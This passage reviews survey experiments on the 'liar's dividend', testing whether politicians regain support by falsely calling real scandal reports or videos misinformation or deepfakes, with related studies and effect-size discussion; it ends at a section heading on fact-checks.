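# The "liar's dividend" study: do politicians gain by calling real scandals fake?

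## What is the liar's dividend, and how did the authors test it?

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling true, damaging information fake. It depends on an audience that knows convincing fakes exist, including deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. A politician caught on tape can then claim that the tape is fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether voters reward such a lie. They found that the lie helped the politician against a written report but mostly failed against video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, looked for earlier experiments on the question and could name only this series.

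### From a legal warning to a question about voters

The term "liar's dividend" comes from two American legal scholars, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. *Deep Fakes* (2018) surveys the damage that the technology might do to individuals, elections and national security. The earlier cases all involve someone using a fake to convince people of an event that never took place, but the last harm it describes is that someone can lie by denying a real event.

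*Deep Fakes* describes two ways the accused can lie about a real scandal. They can forge a recording that appears to contradict the charge, which is risky because someone may expose the forgery. Or they can denounce a genuine recording as a deepfake, which requires no technology. The second lie gets easier as the public learns more about deepfakes, so the article says the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". Chesney and Citron also expected bias to help the accused, since deepfakes give people who don't want to believe a charge a respectable reason to doubt it. This was a forecast, and they had no data on whether such denials work.

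Schiff and colleagues turned the forecast into a question about political accountability. Voters can punish misconduct only if news of it changes what they think of the politician, so a politician who keeps their support by denying the story escapes the penalty. Chesney and Citron had written about recordings, but Schiff and colleagues extended the idea to written stories, which politicians were already calling "fake news". They cite leaders in a dozen countries besides the United States who had taken up the phrase, and they read its spread as a sign that politicians find the tactic useful. The spread alone is weak evidence that the tactic works, because politicians may well repeat one that does nothing for them. An experiment can test whether it helps them.

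### Two denials, two strategies

In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia. He acknowledged that people had seen what they had seen, but said, "I have seen fake photos that date back to 2012", and asked for patience. He did not give a different account of what the police had done. Schiff and colleagues call this strategy informational uncertainty, in which a politician says there is so much misinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

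The strategy should work on people who want to hold accurate beliefs. A voter hears of a scandal and thinks less of the politician. When the politician denies it, the voter has two conflicting accounts and no trusted way to choose between them. The voter then believes the scandal less, and their opinion of the politician partly recovers. The authors expected the largest effect among people in the political middle, who have no strong loyalty to guide their judgment.

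Jim Fouts, an American mayor, responded more combatively in the same year to recordings of him making derogatory comments about women and Black people. Experts had confirmed the recordings, but Fouts called them "phony, engineered tapes" and accused his opponents of releasing them to "hijack" a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. This strategy is called oppositional rallying, in which the politician blames opponents and appeals to supporters. Supporters who learn something ugly about a politician they favour feel the strain of holding two incompatible attitudes, and the accusation gives them a reason to keep supporting the politician. The authors expected this strategy to work best among co-partisans, meaning respondents who share the politician's party. Out-partisans, who belong to the opposing party, might not increase their support at all, or might even punish the attempt.

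Real denials often mix the two strategies, and the authors took some time to separate them. An early description of the project, preserved in beSpacific's *The Liar's Dividend*, calls the second strategy "rhetorical cover" and still includes an accusation of foul play by the opposition in the uncertainty strategy. The experiments use a separate statement for each strategy. Neither strategy has to be believed to work. A defiant denial might also win support by making the politician look strong or by signalling a shared distrust of the mainstream media.

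From this reasoning the authors drew three hypotheses:

- **Liar's Dividend Hypothesis.** After a scandal, a claim of misinformation raises average support for the politician compared with no response, an apology or a simple denial (a statement that the story is untrue, with no mention of misinformation).
- **Deepfakes Hypothesis.** The gain over no response is smaller when people see the scandal on video than when they read about it.
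- **Trust in Media Hypothesis.** Claims of misinformation lower trust in the media.

The second of these rests on research suggesting that people find video hard to dismiss because they treat it as close to direct experience. Other research, however, had found deepfakes no more persuasive than false text. The third concerns effects beyond a single scandal. If each false claim also reduced trust in the press, the next one would be easier to get away with.

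### The authors and the five studies

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff are political scientists at Purdue University, where they co-direct the Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL). Natália Bueno is a political scientist at Emory University. In a 2024 commentary for the Brookings Institution, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, the three trace their interest to 2018, when the comedian and director Jordan Peele released a deepfake of Barack Obama to raise awareness of fake news.

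Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran a pilot in August 2020 and the first full study in February 2021. They had completed three studies when they submitted the article to the *American Political Science Review* in April 2022, and they added two more that November, while it was under review. They posted a preprint, *The Liar's Dividend*, in 2023. The journal accepted the article in December 2023 and published it online in February 2024 and in print in 2025. All the answers therefore date from the end of 2022 or earlier, when tools for generating images and video were only beginning to reach a wide public.

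| Study | Date | Platform | Respondents | Scandal shown as | Responses compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | Lucid | 2,503 | Text or video | No response; informational uncertainty; oppositional rallying |
| 2 | April or May 2021 | Lucid | 2,518 | Text | No response or informational uncertainty; then, with a second scandal, no response or oppositional rallying |
| 3 | October 2021 | Lucid | 2,996 | Text | Informational uncertainty; simple denial; apology |
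| 4 | November 2022 | Prolific | 4,432 | Text or video | Same as Study 1 |
| 5 | November 2022 | Lucid | 2,838 | Text | No response; informational uncertainty; oppositional rallying |

Schiff and colleagues date Study 2 to April 2021 in the article's main text but to May in the overview table and figure notes. They registered their plan for the study on 29 April, so the survey may have run across both months. Study 2 also had a fact-checking arm.

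Study 4 repeats Study 1 with a larger sample from a different source, and only these two studies include video. Across all five studies, 11,820 people read about a scandal and 3,467 watched one on video. Study 3 has no group in which the politician stays silent, so it can compare the three replies with each other but not with saying nothing.

Lucid and Prolific both supply paid survey respondents. According to the article's supplement, *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, between 37% and 44% of respondents in the Lucid studies passed both attention checks, compared with 96% on Prolific. The authors kept inattentive respondents in their main analyses to avoid selection bias. People who skim the statements can hardly react to them, so including them probably makes the estimates smaller. The Prolific sample has a different weakness: only 12% identified as Republican, compared with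 28% of the American public. Random assignment keeps the comparisons within Study 4 fair, but they provide less evidence about Republicans than the sample size suggests.

### What a respondent saw

Participants in Study 1 first consented and read a warning that some material was offensive and that the researchers would withhold some information until the end. The survey then randomly assigned each participant, regardless of party, to a real remark by one of two Democrats (Jesse Jackson or John Murtha) or two Republicans (Tim James or Todd Akin). The remarks concerned matters such as race and gender. The authors chose them with the help of a pilot study, in which people rated the stories as similarly embarrassing and as plausible targets for digital fakery.

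Each participant either watched a subtitled clip of about ten seconds or read its transcript, and could not move on until ten seconds had passed. The researchers cropped news banners out of the clips so that participants would react to the politician and not to a particular broadcaster.

Participants outside the control group next see a response from the politician, which the researchers invented. The politician calls the story "false and misleading" or, for participants who watched the clip, calls the video a deepfake. The researchers avoided the words "fake news" because their pilot had shown them to be polarising. Williamson quotes the rest of the wording in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a brief for the research network EGAP. In the informational uncertainty version, the politician blames the amount of misinformation in circulation and says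 "you can't know what's true these days". In the oppositional rallying version, the politician says "my opponents would say anything to hurt me" and adds "my supporters know who's really on their side."

She then rates statements on a five-point scale from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". Two measure whether she believes the story and two whether she trusts the media. The main outcome comes from another four, which measure whether she would support, vote for and donate to the politician, and defend the politician against critics. Study 5 added a more precise question about belief, on whether the politician "really said" the words in the story.

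### How the support index works

The authors combine the four support answers into one number, the support index. Hardly anyone offers to donate, while many people will express mild support, so the raw answers would not average well. They therefore first convert each answer to a z-score, which is its distance from the average answer to that question divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. The index is the mean of the four z-scores. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

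| Question | Her answer | Average answer | SD | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | +1.0 |
| Defend | 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Vote for | 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | +0.5 |
| Donate to | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

Her index is (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0) ÷ 4 = 0.25, a little above the average respondent's, even though she refused to donate.

The authors estimate the effect of a claim by comparing the average index in the group that saw it with the average in the group that did not. Random assignment already makes the groups alike apart from chance, but the authors also control for party, age, education and other traits in a regression to make the estimate more precise.

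The results are in SDs. On the invented "support" question above, an effect of 0.2 SD would be 0.24 of a point on the five-point scale, roughly the change if one respondent in four moved up one step and the rest stayed put. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the exact middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. Schiff and colleagues cite a convention in psychology that treats 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

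### Ethics and changes of plan

The authors deceived respondents by attributing statements to politicians who never made them. The apology in Study 3 was the closest to a real statement, because the authors modelled it on Murtha's own. They limited the deception by using real scandals instead of making a deepfake. After the last question, they told respondents what they had invented and gave them links to advice on spotting false news. They also chose politicians who were not in office or running for it, so that the survey could not sway anyone's vote.

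The drawback of that last precaution is that respondents may care little about a politician who is no longer active. The authors admit that the effect could be larger or smaller for a sitting leader, who has allies and friendly media to repeat the denial but also faces voters who have largely made up their minds.

The authors pre-registered each study, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, but they later departed from these plans in several places. The largest change was in how they grouped the data to test the main hypothesis. They had planned to combine text with video, and both strategies into a single "allegation" group, because they feared that small groups would hide a real effect. The published article reports the results separately, as reviewers requested. In Study 3, they had planned to compare the claim of misinformation with apologies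 and denials taken together, but at the editor's suggestion they used the apology alone as the baseline. They also changed the partisan comparison from strong co-partisans against everyone else to co-partisans, independents and out-partisans.

Changes like these can let researchers choose the analysis that best supports their theory, and splitting one test into four makes a false positive more likely. The risk looks modest here because *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* lists the departures with reasons and includes the pooled results, and Study 4 repeated the separate comparisons on new respondents. Pooling would also have averaged text and video together, obscuring the difference that the Deepfakes Hypothesis is about.

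## Against a written report, how much does a false claim help, and why?

People who read about a scandal and then read the politician's false claim that it was misinformation supported the politician more than people who saw no response. Schiff and colleagues tested this for each strategy in Studies 1, 2, 4 and 5. Averaging the four studies, with more weight on the more precise ones, they estimate a gain in support of 0.17 SD for informational uncertainty and 0.21 SD for oppositional rallying.

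### The size of the gain

In Study 1, informational uncertainty raised support by 0.19 SD and oppositional rallying raised it by 0.15 SD. In Study 4, which repeated Study 1, the gains were slightly larger, at 0.24 and 0.21 SD. Across the four studies, seven of the eight tests showed a statistically significant gain. By the usual standard (p < 0.05), that means chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in twenty if the claim had no effect. The exception appears to be informational uncertainty in Study 2, where the gain of 0.08 SD fell just short of that standard.

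In Study 1, about 44% of the people who saw no response from the politician disagreed that they would "support the politician", compared with 32–34% of those who saw a claim of misinformation. In Study 4, the figures were 58% and about 49%. These comparisons are between different people, since nobody rated the politician both before and after the claim. Every respondent saw a scandal, so the surveys don't measure how much support the politician lost because of it, or what share of that loss the lie reversed.

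Schiff and colleagues describe effects of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) as medium, but the benchmark they cite is for correlations. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) call a correlation of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, a difference of 0.2 SD converts to a correlation of about 0.10. By Funder and Ozer's standard, the gain is small, and a medium one would be about 0.4 SD.

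A small effect can still matter. Funder and Ozer give a correlation of 0.11 between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose, and 0.10 between how credible a speaker seems and how persuasive they are. They illustrate a correlation of 0.10 as 55 successes per hundred people with a treatment and 45 without it. The share of opponents fell by 9 to 12 points, a difference of about that size, after a single short statement.

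Respondents were reluctant to donate regardless of what the politician said, so including the donation question in the support index slightly reduces the measured gain. Without that question, the gains in Study 4 are 0.25 and 0.22 SD. Attentive respondents reacted at least as strongly as the full sample, so careless answering probably did not create the effect.

### Opponents soften, supporters return

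The authors expected informational uncertainty to work best on independents, but it helped the politician no more among them than among co-partisans. It helped less among out-partisans, but that difference was no longer significant when the authors looked only at attentive respondents.

Schiff and colleagues predicted that oppositional rallying would work best on co-partisans, and the results partly supported this. Co-partisans showed the largest gain of any group, 0.28 SD, but it was not statistically distinguishable from the gain among independents. Out-partisans also moved towards the politician, by 0.17 SD, with no sign of the backlash that the researchers had thought possible. The gap between co-partisans and out-partisans was significant in the full sample (p = 0.028) but not among attentive respondents (p = 0.159). The originally planned comparison, between strong co-partisans and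 everyone else, also showed no significant difference in Study 1.

These patterns held for Democrats and Republicans separately, even when the authors took each person's party from the survey company's earlier records. This check matters because a statement about political enemies might change how people describe their own loyalties a minute later. The authors connect the result with work by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who found that persuasive information tends to move different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts.

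However, a similar gain in SDs can mean different things in an election. The table shows how people answered the statement "I would support the politician" after reading a report of a scandal. It adds up the answers that *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* gives for each party group.

| Answer | Study | No response | Informational uncertainty | Oppositional rallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
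| Co-partisans who agree | 1 | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| | 4 | 23% | 40% | 36% |
| | 5 | 31% | 40% | 49% |
| Out-partisans who agree | 1 | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| | 4 | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| | 5 | 23% | 17% | 23% |
| Out-partisans who strongly disagree | 1 | 39% | 24% | 26% |
| | 4 | 72% | 55% | 59% |
| | 5 | 42% | 31% | 28% |

Among co-partisans, the share willing to support the politician rose by at least 8 points in every comparison. Among out-partisans, it did not rise consistently, and with informational uncertainty it was lower in two of the three studies. However, the share of out-partisans who strongly disagreed fell by more than 10 points in every comparison. The false claim therefore won back some of the politician's own side and made the other side less hostile, but it would probably win few votes across party lines. These are raw percentages, and some groups had only about 100 people, so single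 figures deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

### Is it the misinformation or the denial?

The two strategies produced similar gains among similar people. In both, the politician calls the story "false and misleading". Perhaps that shared statement produces most of the gain, and what follows about misinformation or opponents adds little.

Study 3, which included a simple denial and an apology, is relevant to this possibility. It left out oppositional rallying because informational uncertainty refers more directly to the spread of misinformation.

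| Comparison | Difference in support | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of misinformation over apology | 0.10 SD | 0.012 |
| Simple denial over apology | 0.05 SD | 0.252 |
| Claim of misinformation over simple denial | 0.06 SD | 0.167 |

Politicians kept more support by falsely claiming misinformation than by apologizing. Williamson points out that this creates a perverse incentive, since owning up may be better for public trust but misleading voters is the better way for a politician to keep their support. The advantage is small, half the size of what Funder and Ozer would call a small effect when their benchmark is converted into standard deviations.

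It remains unproven that mentioning misinformation helps more than a simple denial, as this part of the Liar's Dividend Hypothesis predicts. The claim of misinformation beat the apology significantly and the simple denial did not, but both could differ from the apology by similar amounts and fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 line. The last row of the table compares the claim with the denial directly, and the claim's lead of 0.06 SD could easily be chance. The range of effects compatible with the results, calculated from the published p-value, runs from a very slight disadvantage for the claim to a lead of about 0.14 SD.

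Study 3 included no silent politician for comparison, so it gives no direct estimate of how much a simple denial gains. In the other studies, claiming informational uncertainty beat silence by 0.17 SD. Subtracting the 0.06 SD lead that this claim had over a simple denial in Study 3 leaves about 0.11 SD, so roughly two-thirds of the gain might come from denying the scandal at all. This estimate is rough because it combines surveys with different respondents and the 0.06 SD lead is itself uncertain.

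Schiff and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that today's liars gain little more than liars always have, so the modern information environment adds little to an old tactic. The other is that this environment has made every denial more effective, including simple ones. A voter who already worries about fake news may hear "this story is untrue" and think of misinformation without being prompted. A politician who mentions misinformation would then gain little over one who doesn't, even though widespread misinformation was helping both.

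The authors say their study cannot settle which of the two readings is right. All the respondents to Study 3 lived in the same country in October 2021, amid the same news about misinformation. To find out, researchers would need to compare how the same denial works on people who have misinformation on their minds and people who do not. Without that comparison, there is no direct test of Chesney and Citron's central forecast that lies of this kind work better as the public learns about fakes. The experiments do establish that a false denial framed as a complaint about misinformation works better than silence or apology when the evidence is written.

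Mentioning misinformation may lower out-partisans' belief in a scandal more than a simple denial does, but the evidence is one subgroup result. Compared with an apology, a simple denial lowered belief by 0.39 SD among co-partisans but only 0.06 SD among out-partisans. A claim of misinformation lowered out-partisans' belief by about 0.21 SD. People may dismiss a flat denial from a politician in the other party more readily than a remark about how hard it is to know the truth. However, the authors made many such comparisons and found no matching difference in support.

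### Do people stop believing the scandal?

In theory, informational uncertainty wins back support by making people doubt the story, but belief in the story did not change significantly in Studies 1, 2 and 4.

The researchers suspected the wording of their earlier surveys, which asked whether respondents believed "the story about the politician" and whether they thought it was true. Someone who had just read a rebuttal might take "the story" to mean either the original report or the politician's account of it. Study 5 removed that ambiguity by quoting the offensive remark in the question.

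On this question, 44% of the control group believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% after informational uncertainty and 35% after oppositional rallying. These drops of 0.15 and 0.14 SD are both significant. Many people who would otherwise have believed it seem to have become unsure. The share choosing the midpoint of the scale rose from 31% to 36% and 38%, while the share rejecting the scandal rose by only about 3 points. This fits well with the idea that false claims work by creating uncertainty, except that the rallying statement had the same effect even though it didn't include the claim that the truth was hard to know.

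The movement towards the midpoint also explains why one of the authors' earlier predictions failed. They expected informational uncertainty to make answers about belief more varied, but in Study 1 the answers were, if anything, closer together. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* acknowledges that the reasoning behind the prediction may have been wrong. People who lose confidence in a strong opinion move towards the middle of the scale, so answers across the group can become more alike as individuals become less certain.

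The improved question makes Study 5 the best evidence on belief, but it is still one study against three. The researchers had also planned to measure how each person's belief changed between a question before the rebuttal and one after it. They didn't use this as their main analysis because the two questions were worded differently. It produced the same result, which makes it less likely that they found an effect only by switching measures.

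In Study 2, people who had read the informational uncertainty statement were asked whether they believed the politician's claim that the story was false. Those who believed the claim should have been less likely to believe the story, but the correlation between the two beliefs was −0.003, or essentially zero. Their other answers did fit the theory. Among those who believed the claim, 81% agreed that "it's hard to know what's true these days", compared with 74% of those who did not believe it, and 42% said the rebuttal had affected their support, compared with 8%.

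The authors call these results puzzling. They suggest that belief and support may be disconnected, or that the answers reflect expressive reporting, in which people choose answers to show whose side they are on instead of stating what they think. The ambiguous question may also partly explain the results. In Study 5, which used clearer wording, people who believed the rebuttal were less likely to believe the scandal (r = −0.22). The correlation was stronger among attentive respondents (r = −0.40), so careless answers may also have hidden part of the relationship in Study 2.

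None of this shows how much of the gain in support comes from changes in whether people believe the scandal. Researchers often estimate such a share with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. Schiff and colleagues decided against one because they did not find its assumptions credible. They could randomly assign the politician's reply but not people's beliefs. People who already like a politician may be more likely both to doubt a scandal and to offer support, which would make the doubt look like a cause of the support even if it had no effect. Grohmann and colleagues ran a mediation analysis in their later experiment with video and attributed about a sixth of the gain over an apology to people taking the video for a deepfake, but their estimate depends on similar assumptions.

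Lower belief probably does not explain all of the gain in support. The claims lowered belief by about 0.15 SD in Study 5 and raised support by about 0.2 SD across the studies. If lower belief produced the whole gain, a one-SD fall in belief would have to raise support by more than one SD, which is implausible unless the question measured belief badly. Schiff and colleagues call belief a plausible pathway but not the only one. A rebuttal might also persuade people that the politician is determined to stay in office or willing to take on the press, but the researchers did not measure either impression, so these explanations are guesses.

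### Trust in the media

Neither strategy significantly changed trust in the media compared with no response in any of the four studies, contrary to the authors' prediction. The seven estimates range from −0.08 to +0.03 SD. The precision-weighted average of the four estimates for informational uncertainty is about −0.03 SD, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

One possible reason is that trust in the media had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of respondents in the control groups said they trusted it. Another possible reason is that a message about one politician mostly changes opinions of that politician, as Coppock's research would suggest.

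Study 3 gave a different result. Compared with an apology, trust in the media was 0.12 SD lower after a claim of misinformation and 0.09 SD lower after a simple denial. The difference between the claim and the denial was not significant. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the apology may have raised trust, because a politician who apologises confirms that the journalists got the story right. This would reconcile the results, since trust would be about the same after the lie as after silence, and higher after an apology. No study included both silence and an apology, so this explanation is untested. Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between a deepfake claim and an apology, but with 182 participants they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more, far larger than the 0.12 SD in Study 3.

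If false claims of misinformation reduce trust in the press, they may need to be repeated to have that effect. Respondents in these surveys read one or two short statements and answered within minutes, while a politician can repeat the same accusation for years. Schiff and colleagues leave the effect of repeated claims to future research.

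## Does calling a real video a deepfake work?

When the evidence was a video, the lie usually failed. Schiff and colleagues showed real clips to part of their sample in Studies 1 and 4. In three of the four tests, a politician who called the clip a deepfake did not get significantly more support than one who said nothing. The exception was oppositional rallying in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 SD. A German experiment in 2024 found a far larger benefit, but it compared the lie with an apology instead of silence.

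### The lie against silence

In Study 1, 1,254 people received the video version, and neither strategy raised support. The difference between text and video was significant for both informational uncertainty (p = 0.048) and oppositional rallying (p = 0.041). This supports the Deepfakes Hypothesis, although both p-values are only just below 0.05. The authors had not predicted that the gain would disappear entirely.

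Study 4 repeated the test with 2,146 people. Informational uncertainty failed again, but oppositional rallying worked this time. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* describes the effect of oppositional rallying as statistically indistinguishable from its effect after a written report.

The supplement also gives the Study 4 results for a support index that excludes the donation question. The last row of the table treats both strategies as a single claim.

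| Gain in support over silence, Study 4 | Written report | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | 0.25 SD | 0.06 SD |
| Oppositional rallying | 0.22 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Both strategies combined | 0.23 SD | 0.11 SD |

When the strategies are combined, the false claims did raise support after a video (p < 0.05), by a little under half as much as after a written report. Under the original plan to combine them, Study 4 would count as modest evidence that calling a real video a deepfake works. The article's conclusion that such claims are largely ineffective depends partly on reporting the strategies separately.

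The same figures don't establish that rallying works better than informational uncertainty against video. The two gains differ by 0.09 SD, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.1 for that difference. The estimate for informational uncertainty is compatible with anything from a slight loss of support to a gain of about 0.17 SD, so Study 4 could have missed a small benefit.

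### Why did rallying work in 2022 but not in 2021?

Schiff and colleagues suggest that the public had become more familiar with deepfakes. In Study 1, 22% of respondents said they had not heard of the technology, compared with 8% in Study 4. Greater awareness should make any deepfake claim more plausible, and it should help the informational uncertainty strategy most, but that strategy still failed. The two surveys also recruited from different platforms, so part of the drop may reflect who takes surveys on Prolific rather than what Americans learned in 21 months.

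Study 4 also ran just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party feeling may have been unusually strong. "The Liar's Dividend" cites a drop in self-described independents, from 27% in Study 1 to 23%. This is weak support, because the share rises from 32% to 47% in the table of sample characteristics in *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*, which uses the broader category "Independent/Other". If the election had made people more receptive to attacks on opponents, rallying should also have improved more than uncertainty after written reports, but both improved by about the same amount, 0.05 to 0.06 SD.

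The change of platform may also matter because respondents in Study 1 could let the ten-second timer run out without pressing play, then read a politician's denial of a clip they had never watched. The researchers did not track clicks in that study, but they did in Study 4, where 99% of those assigned a video clicked on it. However, the results for attentive respondents in Study 1 were much the same as for the full sample, which is hard to explain if unwatched videos were hiding a real effect.

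Chance is another possible explanation, though not a very likely one, since the rallying gain in the table is nearly three times its standard error. The authors say they cannot settle the question. The effect of rallying against video has appeared in only one of two attempts, so it needs another replication before anyone relies on it.

### A deepfake claim asserts more

Schiff and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their comparison of text and video. Calling a written story "false and misleading" only denies it, while calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody set out to forge a recording. Voters may find the forgery harder to believe, so the wording may partly explain the weaker results for video. The comparison would have been cleaner if the politician had called the video "false and misleading" instead of a deepfake.

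Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested something close to this. They showed 788 Dutch adults a real video of Frans Timmermans presenting the European Union's Green Deal, a programme of climate policies. Some participants then read a fabricated fact-check saying the video contained inaccurate claims. Others read one saying the video was a deepfake made by the "climate lobby" to hide the truth. The rest read none at that stage. Three days later, everyone answered the questions again, and some of those who had not seen a fact-check received one.

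Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, as the wording explanation would predict, but the two accusations lowered the video's credibility by similar amounts. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's average credibility rating on a seven-point scale was 4.37 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the milder accusation and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. In the main experiment, the loss of credibility persisted after three days. People can apparently doubt an accusation and still trust the video less because of it, so the stronger wording may not be why the deepfake claims failed in Studies 1 and 4.

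One flaw in the result is that two groups that had been treated identically up to that point differed significantly in how credible they found the video. The deepfake group found it significantly less credible than two of the three groups without a fact-check did, but not than the third.

The false accusation raised doubts about the video, but support for the Green Deal did not differ significantly between the groups in either wave. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that Dutch opinion on climate policy may be too settled for one fact-check to shift. Their experiment also did not involve a scandal, and the accusation came from a supposed fact-checker, who has more authority than a politician with an obvious motive to lie. The experiment shows that a false accusation can make people doubt a real video, but not that this doubt would help a politician caught in a scandal.

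### The lie against a confession

Grohmann and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that calling a real video a deepfake doesn't work. They draw on truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what they are told unless something makes them suspicious. This default applies to a politician's statement about a recording as well as to the recording itself. As deepfakes become more realistic and more widely discussed, a video gives people less reason to reject the politician's statement.

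In early 2024, the researchers recruited participants through German-language social media and a survey-exchange site. After they removed careless responses, 182 people remained. Their average age was 30, and 63% were students. Each participant watched a real clip of one of two American state legislators slurring and pausing while speaking, and was asked to imagine finding it on social media alongside an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or used the informational uncertainty strategy by calling the video a deepfake.

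Participants rated the politician's leadership ability on traits such as competence and reliability, then judged whether someone had technically manipulated the video. Both scales run from 1 to 7, and 4 on the manipulation scale means "undecided".

| Average rating | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, Texas Republican | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership, Connecticut Democrat | 4.07 | 3.01 |
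| Manipulation, Texas Republican | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Manipulation, Connecticut Democrat | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gap in leadership ratings is about 1.2 points, or roughly one SD. In Study 3, a claim of misinformation beat an apology by only 0.10 SD. Several differences between the experiments could help explain why this gap is ten times as large. Being drunk at work bears directly on competence and reliability, which the German participants were rating. They had no party loyalty towards these politicians and probably no earlier opinion of them. The clips also left room for doubt, because illness or exhaustion can slur speech, and an apology removes that doubt. The offensive remarks in Study 3 were explicit, so an apology conceded less.

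None of this contradicts the failures in Studies 1 and 4, because those studies compared the lie with silence. If the German participants would have given a silent politician a leadership rating of about 4.2, the deepfake claim gained the politician nothing, and the whole gap came from the damage done by confessing. If they would have rated a silent politician at 3, the lie raised the rating by the full 1.2 points. Grohmann and colleagues did not test a silent politician, so their data fit either case, and they recommend adding one in future work. Their result still counts as a liar's dividend under Schiff and colleagues' hypothesis, which includes apologies among the alternatives to lying. It is relevant to a politician deciding whether to confess to something on video, but tells little to one deciding whether to speak at all.

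The manipulation ratings have the same ambiguity. An apology confirms that a clip is genuine, so it may have lowered suspicion as much as the deepfake claim raised it. People who saw the Texas clip and read the apology still gave an average rating of 4.09, meaning they were undecided about a video that the politician in it had just admitted was real. That is a striking amount of doubt, though the question came directly after a definition of deepfakes, which may have encouraged it.

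Grohmann and colleagues also criticise the choice of videos in the American studies, where respondents rated half of the clips as somewhat familiar. People tend to believe information more readily when they have seen it before, so a voter who remembers a clip from the news is less likely to accept that it is a deepfake. The criticism is reasonable, but it does not fully explain why text and video gave different results. The written reports were transcripts of the same clips, and the lie worked when people read those. Familiarity could explain the difference only if people recognise a clip much more easily than its transcript. That is plausible, but neither team tested it.

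### Viewers who are used to AI video

The comparisons above between a deepfake accusation and no accusation all date from 2022 or earlier. AI video has since become common online, and people may now find recordings easier to dismiss.

Later publications disagree about how much more people trust video than other media. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos of a scandal hurt a politician's reputation and fake written reports did not. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that deepfakes were about as credible as false text or audio. Their participants also often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Such viewers hardly need a politician to tell them a video is fake, and they are the audience for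 oppositional rallying. This study is older than its publication date, however, since Schiff and colleagues cited a 2021 draft of it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a way to think about what has changed. It treats a denial as credible in proportion to how common people believe fabrication to be. Suppose a viewer sees a clip that has passed a deepfake detector. Let *p* be the share of such clips that she believed were fake before the check, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches, and *f* the share of genuine clips that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the clip is fake is:

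*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The higher this probability, the more plausibly a liar can deny a real clip. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips. If a viewer thought 2% of clips were fake, a clip that the detector doesn't flag still has about a 0.5% chance of being fake in her view. If she thought 30% were fake, that chance is about 9% for the same clip and detector. The formula describes what a careful reasoner should believe, and the experiments found only a loose connection between what people believed about a scandal and whom they supported. But it does explain why a result from 2022 could become out of date if viewers come to think that fakes are more common.

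In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had generated a leaked recording of him and two others, which investigators found to be authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% believed him. People who reply to a politician online are not a cross-section of voters, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public believed. The most common objection was that the recording was too intricate for AI, with its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That argument was sensible in 2023, but it gets weaker as the tools improve.

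The 2021 and 2022 results therefore probably understate how well a deepfake claim would work against video now. Against written reports of scandals, which readers already knew could be false, the lie gained politicians about 0.2 SD over silence. If viewers come to trust a clip no more than a transcript, the gain against video should move towards that figure. Grohmann and colleagues raise the possibility that repeated deepfake claims lose credibility and eventually hurt the politician, but their participants, like those in the American studies, saw only one denial of each scandal.

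## What does the study support in policy, and how was it received?

Schiff and colleagues tested one remedy for the liar's dividend, a fact-check that confirms the scandal after the politician has denied it. It seems to work, but the evidence comes from one part of one survey. They base their other recommendations, such as labelling AI-generated content and teaching media literacy, mostly on arguments from outside the experiments. Press and policy accounts have generally reported the main finding accurately, though some leave out the exception for video and some are unclear about the comparison with a simple denial.

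### A fact-check that gets the last word

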